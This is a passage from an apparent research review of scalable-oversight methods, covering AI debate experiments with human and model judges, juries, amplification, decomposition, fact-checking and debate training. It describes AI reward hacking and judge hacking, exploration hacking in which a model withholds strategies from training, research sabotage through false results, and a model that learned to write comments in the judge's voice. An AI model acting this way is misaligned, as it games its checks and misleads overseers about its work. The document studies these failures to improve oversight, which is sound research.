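### Judges who start with a wrong belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on subjects about which many people already have firm opinions. They recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change and asked them to judge factual claims. Some heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides in free text, and others spoke with one adviser. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate. Debate helped sceptics, whose beliefs were further from the evidence, less than it helped people with mainstream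 beliefs. The benefit was up to 4.7 points for sceptics and up to 15.2 points for the mainstream group.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) followed a similar plan with 507 people. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had one true and one false statement. They recruited participants so that about half held a correct general belief about their subject and half held a wrong one.

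Each participant then went through these steps:

1. The participant chose one of the two statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements. Each had an assigned side and three turns of up to 100 words, and neither knew what the participant believed.
3. The participant read the transcript and chose again.

Some participants were given a consultancy instead of a debate, and some discussed the question with others afterwards. No participant saw a decomposition, and there was no hidden passage or verified quotation. No participant judged more than one debate, so, unlike in Rahman and colleagues' study, an earlier debate could not influence the verdict.

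| What the participants did | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The p-values include a correction for multiple comparisons, which raises several of them to 1.0. Only the second row's p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

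That row probably overstates the benefit. This group started well below 50%, which left more room to improve, and its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing for a group of this size. The people in the third and fourth rows had done the same thing up to that point, so the three groups can be averaged. Their simple average rises from about 48% to about 58%, ten points instead of sixteen. This is still good evidence that debate helps people on questions like these, because accuracy rose in all three groups.

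The comparison with consultancy is less certain than it looks from the first two rows, because a gap between 57.6% and 48.8% would appear by chance about a quarter of the time with groups this small. The stronger point against consultancy is that it made people more confident without making them more accurate.

Verdicts given with high confidence after a debate were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled participants who had read a debate alone with those who later discussed it in a group, and found that 61.3% of their verdicts were right. This rose to 75% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, but these were little more than a quarter of the total. A supervisor could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. People who were unsure before the debate also seemed to gain more from it, by about four points, though this difference was not statistically significant.

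### Whether a correction carries over to related questions

In the last row of the table, participants read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same subject. For example, someone who believes supersonic aircraft never existed reads a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s. One side says the policy restricted an existing market, and the other says it paid for exploratory research. The participant must then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A person who concludes from the debate that the aircraft existed should get the second question right too.

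Carro and colleagues report that the benefit of debate carries over to a new question. Accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43% (95% confidence interval for the final figure, 49% to 67%), but the increase was not statistically significant. They also point out that people did about as well on the new question as others did on the original one. The interval for that difference runs from about 13 points worse on the new question to 15 points better, so the data are almost as consistent with the benefit not carrying over at all as with it carrying over.

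A larger version of this experiment would be valuable because, of all these designs, it comes closest to testing whether judges understand how claims depend on each other. To answer the second question, the participant has to reason from a specific claim to a general one, and from that to a different specific claim.

### Models as judges

The same debates had no consistent effect on model judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other large models did not change significantly.

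Most of the large models already knew most of the answers, so debate helped them little. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the models could not have known the answers without the passage, and debate helped them a lot. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better when it supplies missing information than when it has to change an existing belief.

To imitate people with wrong beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold a false view of the subject. The effects of debate again varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are weak evidence of how models handle their own beliefs, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As the researchers acknowledge, a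 model that kept the false view may have given more weight to the first instruction.

The title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgements is therefore too strong, because some did, and three of Elasky and colleagues' five judges improved a great deal. When a critic points to an input on which a program fails, a weak model can check the failure without knowing the answer in advance, but it can check a debater's claim that a market existed in the 1970s only against its own memory.

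The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their results, where Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters and the small open models too far below them. Human judges don't quite fit this pattern, since they still benefited even though the researchers presume the gap was largest for them.

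### Juries and errors that judges share

A single judge with a predictable weakness is vulnerable to judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might reduce this risk, and predict that a larger jury will not help if all its members share the same bias. They leave open how to calibrate and use the jurors' confidence, how diverse the jurors should be, whether they should talk to each other, and whether a jury should include both people and models.

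The mathematics of voting shows why. *SLMJury* (2026), which covers small models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, gives a formula for how much the share of wrong votes varies in a jury of *K* judges:

variance = (1/*K*) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]

Here ε is the chance that one judge is wrong, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance shrinks in proportion to the number of judges if ρ is 0, and extra judges don't reduce it at all if ρ is 1. In between, *K* judges reduce the variance as much as *K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] independent judges would. For example, five judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent judges.

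Correlations that high do occur. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and took several votes from the same model. For judges from the Qwen3 family, the correlation on one test was between 0.94 and 0.97, and taking five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. These models were marking answers without a debate, but there is no obvious reason reading the same debate transcript would make their errors less alike.

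Carro and colleagues tried juries with both people and models. When they combined human verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure in the human experiments. Most of that rise comes from the debate, because individuals in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading it. Weighted voting added about four points to this and simple voting about one. The percentages are consistent with 72 juries. If there were 72, weighting by confidence produced two more correct verdicts than a simple vote. Asking people how sure they are takes almost no effort, so the method is worth using, but this experiment can't establish how much it helps.

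Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. Among people who talked with each other, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Among people who talked with two models, it rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

Discussion had larger effects on juries of models, and some were harmful. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. When consensus was not required, minority judges instructed to believe the right answer abandoned it in 26% of cases, while those instructed to believe the wrong answer abandoned it in 18%. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for that is weak, because the copies were arguing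 from instructions about what to believe, and the false instructions may have influenced them more strongly.

Juries of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they talked to each other, whereas juries of seven copies of one model got slightly worse. The diverse juries also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models, the mix of personas, or both could explain the difference. The result fits the prediction that shared errors limit what a jury can do.

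### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Instead of improving the jury, one can require arguments that survive some errors by the judge. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, proposes such a rule for the debates in the proofs, where people answer questions at the leaves of a tree. The rule assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

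If ε is 5% of the 99 papers about parallel movement in employment, Bob can overturn four answers. That is too few to reverse a majority of 66 papers, which would take 17 changes, but enough to reverse a majority of 50.

The example works because it measures the 5% against those 99 questions. If ε is instead a fraction of all the questions people might ever receive, the 99 are a negligible part of the total, and Bob could overturn every one without exceeding ε. A commenter on the post raised this objection with a more abstract example. UK AISI discusses a related difficulty, which is that people may be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer most debates into that 1%. The relevant error rate is therefore the one on questions that debaters choose, and measuring it would require debaters who are already good at exploiting the judge.

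Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when the correct answers are unknown. One reply was to compare quick judgements with those of larger and more expert teams that have more time. Another was to raise ε until the method stops producing useful work and then lower it a little. The second option gives as much protection as is possible while the method remains useful, which may be less than the judge's errors require.

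### What a verdict on a whole debate cannot show

Carro and colleagues' jury experiments don't test these ideas about recursive debate directly. Their debaters argued for fixed statements and didn't look for the judges' weak points, so the results describe ordinary errors rather than the worst an opponent could provoke. The judges also ruled on whole transcripts, and a jury could do better or worse on the single small claims of a recursive debate.

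The questions were also simple in structure. As Carro and colleagues say, they were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because they needed many steps of reasoning. An honest debater could usually make the case in 300 words. The physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew as trees had dozens of nodes, and the problem of hidden flaws arises only in even longer arguments.

A judge's verdict on a debate depends on both the ability to tell whether claims are true and the ability to tell whether they support the conclusion. A judge who picks the wrong answer may have believed a false claim or failed to see that true claims didn't support the conclusion. The right answer may come from following the argument, but also from recognising a decisive quotation or already knowing the answer. Elasky and colleagues came closest to separating the two abilities when they recorded whether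 judges checked the critic's claims, though this concerns only the first.

An experiment on the second would have to give judges the structure and vary it. In the minimum-wage example, some judges would see a sound tree, some a tree with one false leaf claim, and some a tree whose claims are all true but which omits when the agent chose its analysis. The researchers could then compare how often judges reject each tree, with and without an opponent to point out the omission. If judges caught most of the false leaf claims but few of the omissions, the high accuracies from the hidden-passage studies would be weak evidence that judges can tell when an argument leaves out something important.

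UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a 2025 research agenda, proposes several related experiments. It notes that later studies with people, including Michael and colleagues', did not use cross-examination, so nobody had repeated that test of Barnes and Christiano's remedy for ambiguity. It also says that prover-estimator debate had not been tested empirically, and proposes trying it with human participants. Finally, it suggests making small changes to what people see in a debate and measuring how much the outcome changes, which would show whether arguments in practice have the stability that the proofs require.

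Li and colleagues' protocol works only if people rarely accept a bad decomposition, but none of the experiments with judges measures how often they do.

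## Experiments with decomposition and no opponent

Some research breaks hard tasks into parts without training a second system to attack the result. With no opponent to point out a bad split, the final answer depends much more on whoever splits the task and whoever combines the partial answers. One experiment of this kind, from 2020, came close to measuring how often people accept a bad decomposition.

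### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification divides a question, and a person does the dividing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a person H and a model X that at first answers at random. Training repeats four steps:

1. H receives a question and asks X a subquestion that would help. After a fixed number of subquestions, H uses X's answers to answer the original question.
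2. A second model learns to imitate H from records of which subquestions H asked and how H combined the answers.
3. This imitator takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without any subquestions.

At first X's answers are useless, so X learns to answer only the questions H can answer alone. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. Each round divides a question only once, but X has already learned from the earlier rounds, so if all goes well the final model approximates what a huge team of copies of H would conclude.

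In one of the test tasks, the model X receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and must say where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To find where an item is after 12 shuffles, H asks X where it is after six, and then where an item starting from that position ends up after six more. Once X can handle two or three shuffles, it can learn four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on.

On five tasks of this kind, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, while the other model needed tens of millions of examples. But H was a hand-coded algorithm that had a suitable way to split each task, so Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't test whether people can divide real problems. They expect that people can, and give the example of comparing two designs for a transit system. Copies of X would estimate costs,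 usefulness and risks, and a person would weigh them. The split doesn't have to be efficient, as long as the answer is a little better than the one X would give alone.

Nobody checks the subanswers separately. H sees them and decides how to use them, and there is no outside measure of a good answer, so errors can build up. Suppose each answer in the shuffling task relied on two answers from the level below, and X got 99% of the single shuffles right. After five levels, an answer would depend on 32 single shuffles and would be right only about 72% of the time (0.99³²), unless something corrected the errors.

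### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling divides the evaluation of an answer instead of the question. In ordinary reward modelling, a user rates an agent's outputs, a model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains on the predictions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes using each agent trained this way to help the user rate the next. The first agent learns a task simple enough for the user to evaluate unaided, then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, and so on.

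In one example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. A helper agent would review whether the experiments were sound, whether the text reports them accurately, and whether the paper is clear and new. The user decides which parts of the evaluation to hand over and combines the results into a rating.

Leike and colleagues say that this list of parts has to be exhaustive, because training may worsen any aspect that nobody rates. Suppose the helpers review the code, the data and the prose of the minimum-wage paper, but don't check when the agent chose its analysis. In a single review, this gap lets one bad paper through, but in training it rewards the agent for searching through subgroups, and the agent may learn to do so every time.

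They suggest that one agent could propose the list and another could look for omissions, which would bring back a kind of opponent. They do not settle whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next or whether training can reduce them.

### People who see one step each

The research organisation Ought (2018) tested decomposition with people instead of models. It asked whether a group can do complex thinking when each member sees only a small part of the problem, an idea it called factored cognition. It built a web application, Mosaic, in which participants answered questions by breaking them into subquestions. It built another, Relay, to see how people divide work when they aren't required to use subquestions. In 2019 Ought moved from dividing the work of answering questions to dividing the work of checking an expert's argument.

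In the experiment Ought (2020) describes, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert could add quotations that undermined a step, but could not write an objection. Other participants then judged one step each, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations, while others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. This last task tests the skill that Li and colleagues assume people have.

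Ought collected 1,552 judgements on 49 two-level trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The aggregation rule required every step to hold for a claim to be accepted. At its best setting, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, and rejected 38, of which 14 were true. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

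The researchers found this setting by trying many on the same data. It was also very strict, since a tree passed only if almost none of its roughly 30 judgements fell below 23%. At a more ordinary setting, the method accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

For eight of those nine false claims, judges overlooked that some of the evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. These subclaims seem relevant but don't show that the reviewer was glad about the *political statement*. The reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment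 of history. The second expert could not point this out, because no quotation from the review can show what a list of subclaims leaves out.

Nine trees are too few for a reliable error rate, and the researchers worked out the reasons by reading the trees afterwards. The eight include subclaims that went beyond their quotations as well as main claims that went beyond their subclaims. Still, this is direct evidence that people can miss a gap when they have to judge only the step in front of them.

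For half of the 12 rejected true claims, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small tree. One reviewer conveyed approval of a film through a long paragraph about the everyday indignities its heroine suffers. No single sentence indicates much about the film's quality, so short quotations don't provide the support that the whole paragraph does.

### How a mistake climbs a tree of summaries

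Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied decomposition to whole books, which took their readers more than 12 hours each. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or parts of words), and a model from the GPT-3 family summarised each one. The program then joined 10 to 13 summaries at a time and the model summarised the result. This continued until one summary covered the book, usually three levels above the passages.

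People trained the model by writing or comparing summaries for individual nodes in the tree of summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries. One such task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read a book and summarise it.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received six points out of seven and over 15% received five, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than summaries at any single point in the tree. Wu and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the final summary reflects the errors from every level.

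They give an example from *Pride and Prejudice* of how such an error starts. A man asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The passage alone doesn't make this clear, and the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

At the next level, the model would receive about a dozen summaries, one of which wrongly reports a proposal. A person rating the new summary can check it only against those dozen, so they would count the proposal as accurate and may treat leaving it out as an omission. Each level also shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. A dance would probably be cut, but a summary should keep an event like a proposal, so the mistake makes the sentence more likely to reach the top-level summary. The mistake can also affect summaries of later passages, because the model reads earlier summaries as background.

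Wu and colleagues think letting raters consult the original text might have helped, but their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and the raters' work would have become harder. Current models can read a whole novel at once, but the supervisor may not have time to read it and would then face the same problem as the raters. The tree does help someone who already suspects a mistake, because they can trace the proposal to the passage it came from.

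A book summary can also miss the book's main theme even when every summary it is built from is accurate. The theme may be a love or resentment that shows in small signs across many chapters, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

### Asking a model to find its own flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried a simpler kind of help, in which a model criticises an answer and a person decides whether the criticism is right. Each criticism is in effect one leaf claim. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting. One summary described a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the story takes place in a video game.

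People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Raters with this help also found the intended flaws 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead. A single model learned both to answer and to criticise, so any information it had about a mistake when answering should also have been available when it criticised. It learned from criticisms that people had written and, unlike a debater, got no reward for winning.

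The raters could have read most of these texts themselves in a few minutes. The experiment therefore shows that criticism helps people notice flaws, but it gives little evidence about material too difficult for them to judge alone. Raters who find more flaws may also still reach the wrong verdict on an answer.

The model also learned to judge whether an answer contained a flaw, without naming it. Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of criticisms catching up with these yes-or-no judgements as models got larger. They infer that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their criticisms. Similarly, the honest debater in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates was sure that an argument was wrong but couldn't name the faulty step.

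### Splitting an answer into single facts

Fact-checkers use decomposition on a smaller scale. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split model-written biographies into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT's biographies scored about 58%. Because the score is an average, a text can score well even if its one false claim is the one that matters. Leaving out an important fact does not lower the score.

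Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors. Suppose the minimum-wage paper contains the true sentence "In restaurants, the rise reduced teenage employment by 4%." A careless split produces the claims "The rise reduced teenage employment by 4%" and "The paper covers restaurants". If the fall across all employers was 1%, a checker will reject the first claim, and the true sentence will score 50%.

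Separating a qualifier from its claim can also give a false sentence a perfect score. "The rise reduced teenage employment in every county" might become "The rise reduced teenage employment" and "The data cover every county". Both can be true even if employment rose in several counties, in which case the false sentence scores 100%. A more careful split would keep "in every county" in the claim about employment, but that claim would be just as hard to check as the original sentence.

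Splitting claims into parts made fact-checking more accurate in some studies and less accurate in others. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, explain this as a trade-off between the accuracy gained from checking simpler claims and the errors that splitting adds. In an invented example, a checker accepts a true sentence containing three facts 83% of the time, and a true single fact 95% of the time. If the split is perfect and errors are independent, it accepts all three facts 86% of the time (0.95³). If one split in twenty also damages a claim so that the checker rejects it, the figure drops to 81%, which is lower than for the unsplit sentence.

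Even a perfect split of a text into individual facts can lose the relations between them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built misleading stories out of true statements. Methods that check one fact at a time had trouble telling these from accurate stories, and so did models that judged the text as a whole. Scores fell below 65% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

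### Checking a solution step by step

A mathematical solution has clearer steps than a biography, and human experts can label each step as right or wrong. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example solution in which one step is the claim that, apart from 1, every root of a certain polynomial has an absolute value below 1. In the simplest case the polynomial is *r*² + *r* − 2, which equals (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2), so −2 is a root and the claim is false. A judge can check this by hand, and the rest of that part of the solution depends on the claim.

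In Wang and colleagues' system, several models independently list the faulty steps in a solution. Then either one model merges the lists, or the models argue until they agree. The researchers scored the results against human labels for 200 solutions with about nine steps each. The score, out of 100, combines the share of faulty steps the system finds with the share of sound steps it does not flag.

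A jury of three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus. But this comparison leaves out the best single judge, GPT-5.4, which scored 83.9. The jury's score works out to about 82, because the lowest of the three beaten models scored 69.5 and the jury led by up to 12 points.

All three jurors were the same model, so the gain can't have come from combining models with different weaknesses. More likely, each copy missed different steps, and merging the lists recovered some of them. An extra review helps less when a jury votes on a single verdict, as the juries with closely correlated errors did.

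The labels mark only which steps are wrong, so a jury also gets credit for flagging a faulty step for the wrong reason. A further test suggests that the jury's explanations were somewhat useful. A model retried 877 competition solutions in which the jury had found a defect. It was right 76.2% of the time when given the jury's explanation and 71.2% of the time when given only the locations of the faulty steps.

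A solution can also contain no faulty step and still avoid what the problem was meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call it "solution hacking" when a model reaches the correct answer by guessing, searching or extending a pattern instead of deriving it. For example, a model might compute the first four terms of a sequence, notice that they fit a formula and give the formula as its answer. All four terms are right, but they don't prove the formula. Ren and colleagues argue that checks on single steps may miss such solutions for this reason.

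They report rates of 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They call these rates lower bounds because their automatic judge found only 61% of the hacked solutions experts had identified in a sample of 300. But the same figures imply that the experts considered about a third of the solutions the judge flagged clean, so the true rates could be either lower or higher.

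Their definition also combines two complaints. In one of their examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until six primes gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because a search replaced the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. An examiner measuring skill in number theory has reason to mark the solution down, but a supervisor who just wants the factors doesn't. Neither should be satisfied with the formula guessed from four terms.

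### Questions the model cannot answer

Hidden flaws can arise in amplification even without a dishonest debater. The human, H, may ask the model, X, a question that X can't answer correctly. Because X has learned to answer every question, it may still give a plausible answer.

Suppose H is working on the minimum wage and asks whether teenage employment in the two states would have moved in parallel without the rise. X says yes. If H asks why, X may reply that the states had similar industries, migration and numbers of school leavers. H can question each of these claims and get more reasonable answers. But a question further down may be about what employers would have done without the rise, and X can no more answer that than it can say which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048.

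A tree in which X can answer every question correctly looks the same from the top as one in which it can't. Both have sensible subquestions, reasonable answers and a conclusion that follows from them. H may have to expand the whole tree to tell which kind it is, and amplification is meant to avoid that work.

Training doesn't remove the problem, because X learns to reproduce whatever H concluded with X's help. If that conclusion is wrong, X will repeat it when H asks a harder question. The toy tasks had a partial safeguard. In one, X had to find the shortest path between two points in a network. The hand-coded H checked whether the first stop X proposed was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark instead of an answer if it wasn't. H has no such test for most questions about an economy.

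It would help if the model could reliably flag answers it is uncertain about. The yes-or-no judgements in Saunders and colleagues' study may offer a way to do this, since a model could use them to flag a doubtful answer even when it can't identify the flaw. But this works only when the model has some evidence that the answer is wrong.

### True parts and false conclusions

Checking the parts is a good way to refute a conjunctive argument but a much weaker way to confirm one. A supervisor who accepts a false conclusion has either missed a false leaf claim or accepted a bad split, where a bad split is one whose parts could all be true without the conclusion being true. For any false conclusion, therefore:

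P(accepting it) ≤ P(missing a false leaf claim) + P(accepting a bad split)

Better fact-checkers and more accurate step labels reduce only the chance of missing a false leaf claim. They are enough alone only if the decomposition is known to be good, as in the shuffling task, or if the supervisor can test the conclusion directly, as with the six primes.

The leaves in Ought's trees were quotations from the review, so almost none of the leaf claims were false. Judges still accepted nine of the 25 false claims, and rechecking the quotations would not have prevented any of those errors.

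## Experiments that train models through debate

In most of the experiments so far, the people or models who wrote the arguments did not learn from the verdicts. Training is a harder test of a judge, because reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a reward more likely, whether or not the judge was right to give it. If a judge wrongly accepts one answer in fifty, a test on finished debates would show a small error rate, but a model trained on the judge's verdicts can learn what those answers have in common and produce more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting errors in how it is measured. When the reward is a judge's verdict, it is called judge hacking.

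Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a language model faces a structural problem when it trains on its own verdicts without a reference solution. The verdict should track whether an answer is correct, but a judge shown a plausible answer tends to score its plausibility.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems, using two small models, several judges and no opponent. With one of the judges, the share of the smaller model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With another, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. The wrong answers often looked careful. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it.

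Better judges limited the damage but didn't prevent it. Even the strongest judge accepted about a fifth of wrong answers at the start of training and about half later. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead of for the judge's approval, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the model could have learned more from a better reward.

### What a safety case needs from training

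A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for the research agent that works for twelve hours and returns a paper. The danger they consider is that the agent sabotages research inside an AI company, for example by reporting false results. The developer would train the agent through debate and then defend four claims:

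1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The last two claims depend mostly on how the company uses the agent. The company would keep training the agent through debate during use, so that the agent always has the same reason to be honest. It would run the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection and reset the datacentre after every task. A separately trained version of the model would debate the finished paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time.

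For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that writes out every argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about each leaf claim. Debate has to reach nearly the same answers as this process, which is why the sketch assumes stability and the absence of obfuscated arguments. The process's answers must also be correct, and good human input doesn't guarantee this, because a debater could still shift the meaning of a term between subclaims. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol the sketch relies on, doesn't include it.

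The first claim is about training. When the debaters' scores stop improving, they may still not have found the best strategies. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The safety case therefore needs "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not relying on Bob to hold back. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues don't think a strong safety case is possible today.

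They also acknowledge that a debate about whether a paper contains false claims may miss a paper that is true but misleading. For example, the minimum-wage paper could contain no false statements but leave out when the agent chose its analysis.

### One solution and one critique

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave early evidence that training debaters can help a judge. The researchers trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to win debates against copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement. But the researchers assigned each debater a side, so the experiment could not test whether debate teaches a model to choose right answers.

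In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics and let it choose its own answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acts as the judge.) The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the team did not update it during training. The model being trained started slightly below the judge's level on these problems and soon passed it.

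Each debate had two turns. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob, the same model with a different prompt, wrote a critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

For comparison, the team also trained the model without Bob, so that the judge saw only the solution, and with the correct answers as the reward. At its best point in training, the model solved 72.6% of new problems without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with correct answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with correct answers.

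The gain of two percentage points is small. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison uses three training runs without a critic and four with one.

Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training went on, even though the reward kept rising, while with a critic it stayed near its peak. Comparing only the peaks therefore makes training without a critic look better than it is.

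### Whether the verdict still tracked the truth

To detect judge hacking, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here *TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

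For example, suppose 75 of Alice's 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 70 of these and 5 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.73. If Alice then learns to write more persuasively, without solving any more problems, the judge might accept all 75 right answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.95, but the MCC falls to 0.40.

The MCC fell steadily during training without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. Slower learning may explain part of this difference, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train Alice. Slower learning can't easily explain the higher peak, or why accuracy held up after Alice had stopped improving.

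The transcripts show that, with nobody opposing her, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary Bob. 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated her steps instead of testing them.

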